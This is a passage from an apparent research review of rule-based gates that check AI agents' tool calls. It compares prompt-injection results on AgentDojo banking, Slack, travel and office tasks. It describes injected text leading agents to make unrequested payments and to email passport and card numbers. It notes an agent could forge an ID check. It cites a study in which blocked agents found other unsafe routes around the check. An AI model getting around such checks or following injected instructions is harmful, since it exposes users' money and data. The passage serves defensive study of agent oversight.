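rule:  refuse send_email while the recipient is unknown
       (the predicate reads the argument "recipient")

tool:  send_email(recipients, ...)
```

The tool's argument is `recipients`, with an "s", so the predicate has nothing to read and counts as false. What happens next depends on the form of the rule:

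| Form | Predicate when the fact is missing | Gate's decision | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: refuse while the recipient is unknown | False | Allows every email | Missed violations |
| Precondition: refuse until the recipient is known | False | Refuses every email | False refusals |

A gate that allows every email is harder to notice than one that refuses every email, because users would soon complain about the refusals. On the office-work tasks, five of the six rule-and-tool pairings were inactive in this way. The agent completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks, the same as without a gate, so a company that tested only for lost utility would have found no problem. Attacks succeeded in 7.7% of runs, compared with 7.3% without a gate.

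LeanGuard avoids the problem by treating a missing fact as an error and refusing the call, however the rule is written. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard only as a whole, so their results don't show how many violations this choice prevents. The choice may also block harmless calls, since 13% of the calls that LeanGuard stopped in the DTap attack runs used tools whose effects it couldn't determine, such as general shell commands. Mondl and colleagues' gate also refuses calls if the policy engine fails, but this doesn't help with a missing clause, because their rule set permits any call that no rule forbids.

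Another remedy is to make the agent supply the missing fact. Hong and colleagues did this by adding arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools. Their cancellation tool, for example, also requires a user ID, which the check compares with the ticket owner's ID. This catches accidental mix-ups, but because the agent writes the ID, a manipulated agent could copy the owner's ID from the booking and pass the check. The ID should come from the login session instead.

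NOMOS's own remedy is its argument check, which switches a tool with an inactive rule to a broader predicate that asks whether the user named every target in the call. If no broader predicate is available, it drops the binding. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with counts here converted from their percentages:

| Rules in the gate | Successful attacks (of 105) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 21) |
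|---|---|---|
| None | 74 (70.5%) | 19 (90.5%) |
| Compiled with the predicates written for banking | 19 (18.1%) | 6 (28.6%) |
| Compiled with two more predicates, inactive rules left in | 15 (14.3%) | 12 (57.1%) |
| The same, with inactive rules repaired | 0 (0.0%) | 3 (14.3%) |

Adding predicates improved both security and utility. The new predicates, which a person had to write, let the compiler express clauses about web addresses and message contents that it couldn't express with the banking predicates. The repair then blocked the remaining attacks but also blocked most of the ordinary work.

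On Slack the last two rows differ only by the repair, so the drop from 12 completed tasks to 3 is good evidence of how much the repaired rule reduces task completion. Much of the 57.1% completion rate before the repair depended on the rule not working. A more exact repair that checked only the recipient would probably not have saved many of the nine lost tasks, since Slack tasks often depend on targets that the user hasn't named.

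The repair also worked on the other tasks when Yu and colleagues replayed it over the runs in which an attack had gone through. It refused a call the attacker wanted in all 3 of these runs in travel and all 41 in office work. The live results are harder to interpret because the team compared two separate compilations for these tasks. Successful attacks through a tool call fell from 2.1% to 0.7% in travel and from 7.3% to 0.0% in office work. Benign utility rose from 60% to 70% in travel and fell from 87.5% to 65.0% in office work.

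Neither version of the gate works well for a Slack agent, because one lets through about one attack in seven and the other leaves the agent able to do almost nothing. Yu and colleagues suggest the gate could also accept targets from the workspace's own records, such as existing channels, but they haven't tested whether attackers could exploit this.

### Harm that faithful rules would allow

On the banking tasks, the gate blocked every payment to an attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs (2.8%), the attacker's text still led the agent to send money to someone already in the account's transaction history, for a total of $710. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs (7.9%), and the payments came to $41,250. Of this, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task where the user had only asked a question.

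Yu and colleagues say the policy permits these payments, but under the policy as a whole they look like violations missed because of another weak rule. The clause about recipients does permit them, since it accepts anyone in the transaction history. But another clause forbids any change that the user's own messages don't ask for, and the compiled rule for that clause counts a payment as requested whenever the payee is known.

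Yu and colleagues propose a precondition that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't evaluated it. Either the confirmation clause they dropped from their first banking policy or LeanGuard's single-use confirmations would probably have stopped these payments, but neither team reports testing confirmations against such attacks.

A travel run with Llama is a clearer case of harm that the policy permits. The user had asked the agent to email an address, and an attacker's text got the agent to send the user's passport and credit-card numbers there. The policy forbids sending such details only if the user hasn't named the address, so even a perfectly compiled rule would allow the email. To block it, the company would have to change the policy, for instance by requiring the user to approve the details as well as the address.

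The clause about known payees is likewise only as safe as the process that adds people to the transaction history. If incoming payments count, a stranger could become a known payee by sending the user a small sum. AgentDojo's attacks can't add such records, so their zero success rate on banking doesn't cover this risk. Yu and colleagues suggest that policy writers restrict the clause, for example to people the user has paid recently.

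An agent may also respond to a refusal by breaking the policy another way. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a runtime check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication of this result, which comes from a single study.

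NOMOS did far better on safe completion, a similar measure, but with different agents and graders. Its grader checks only 16 clauses, so a run could still count as safe if the agent, after being refused, got around the gate by breaking some other clause.
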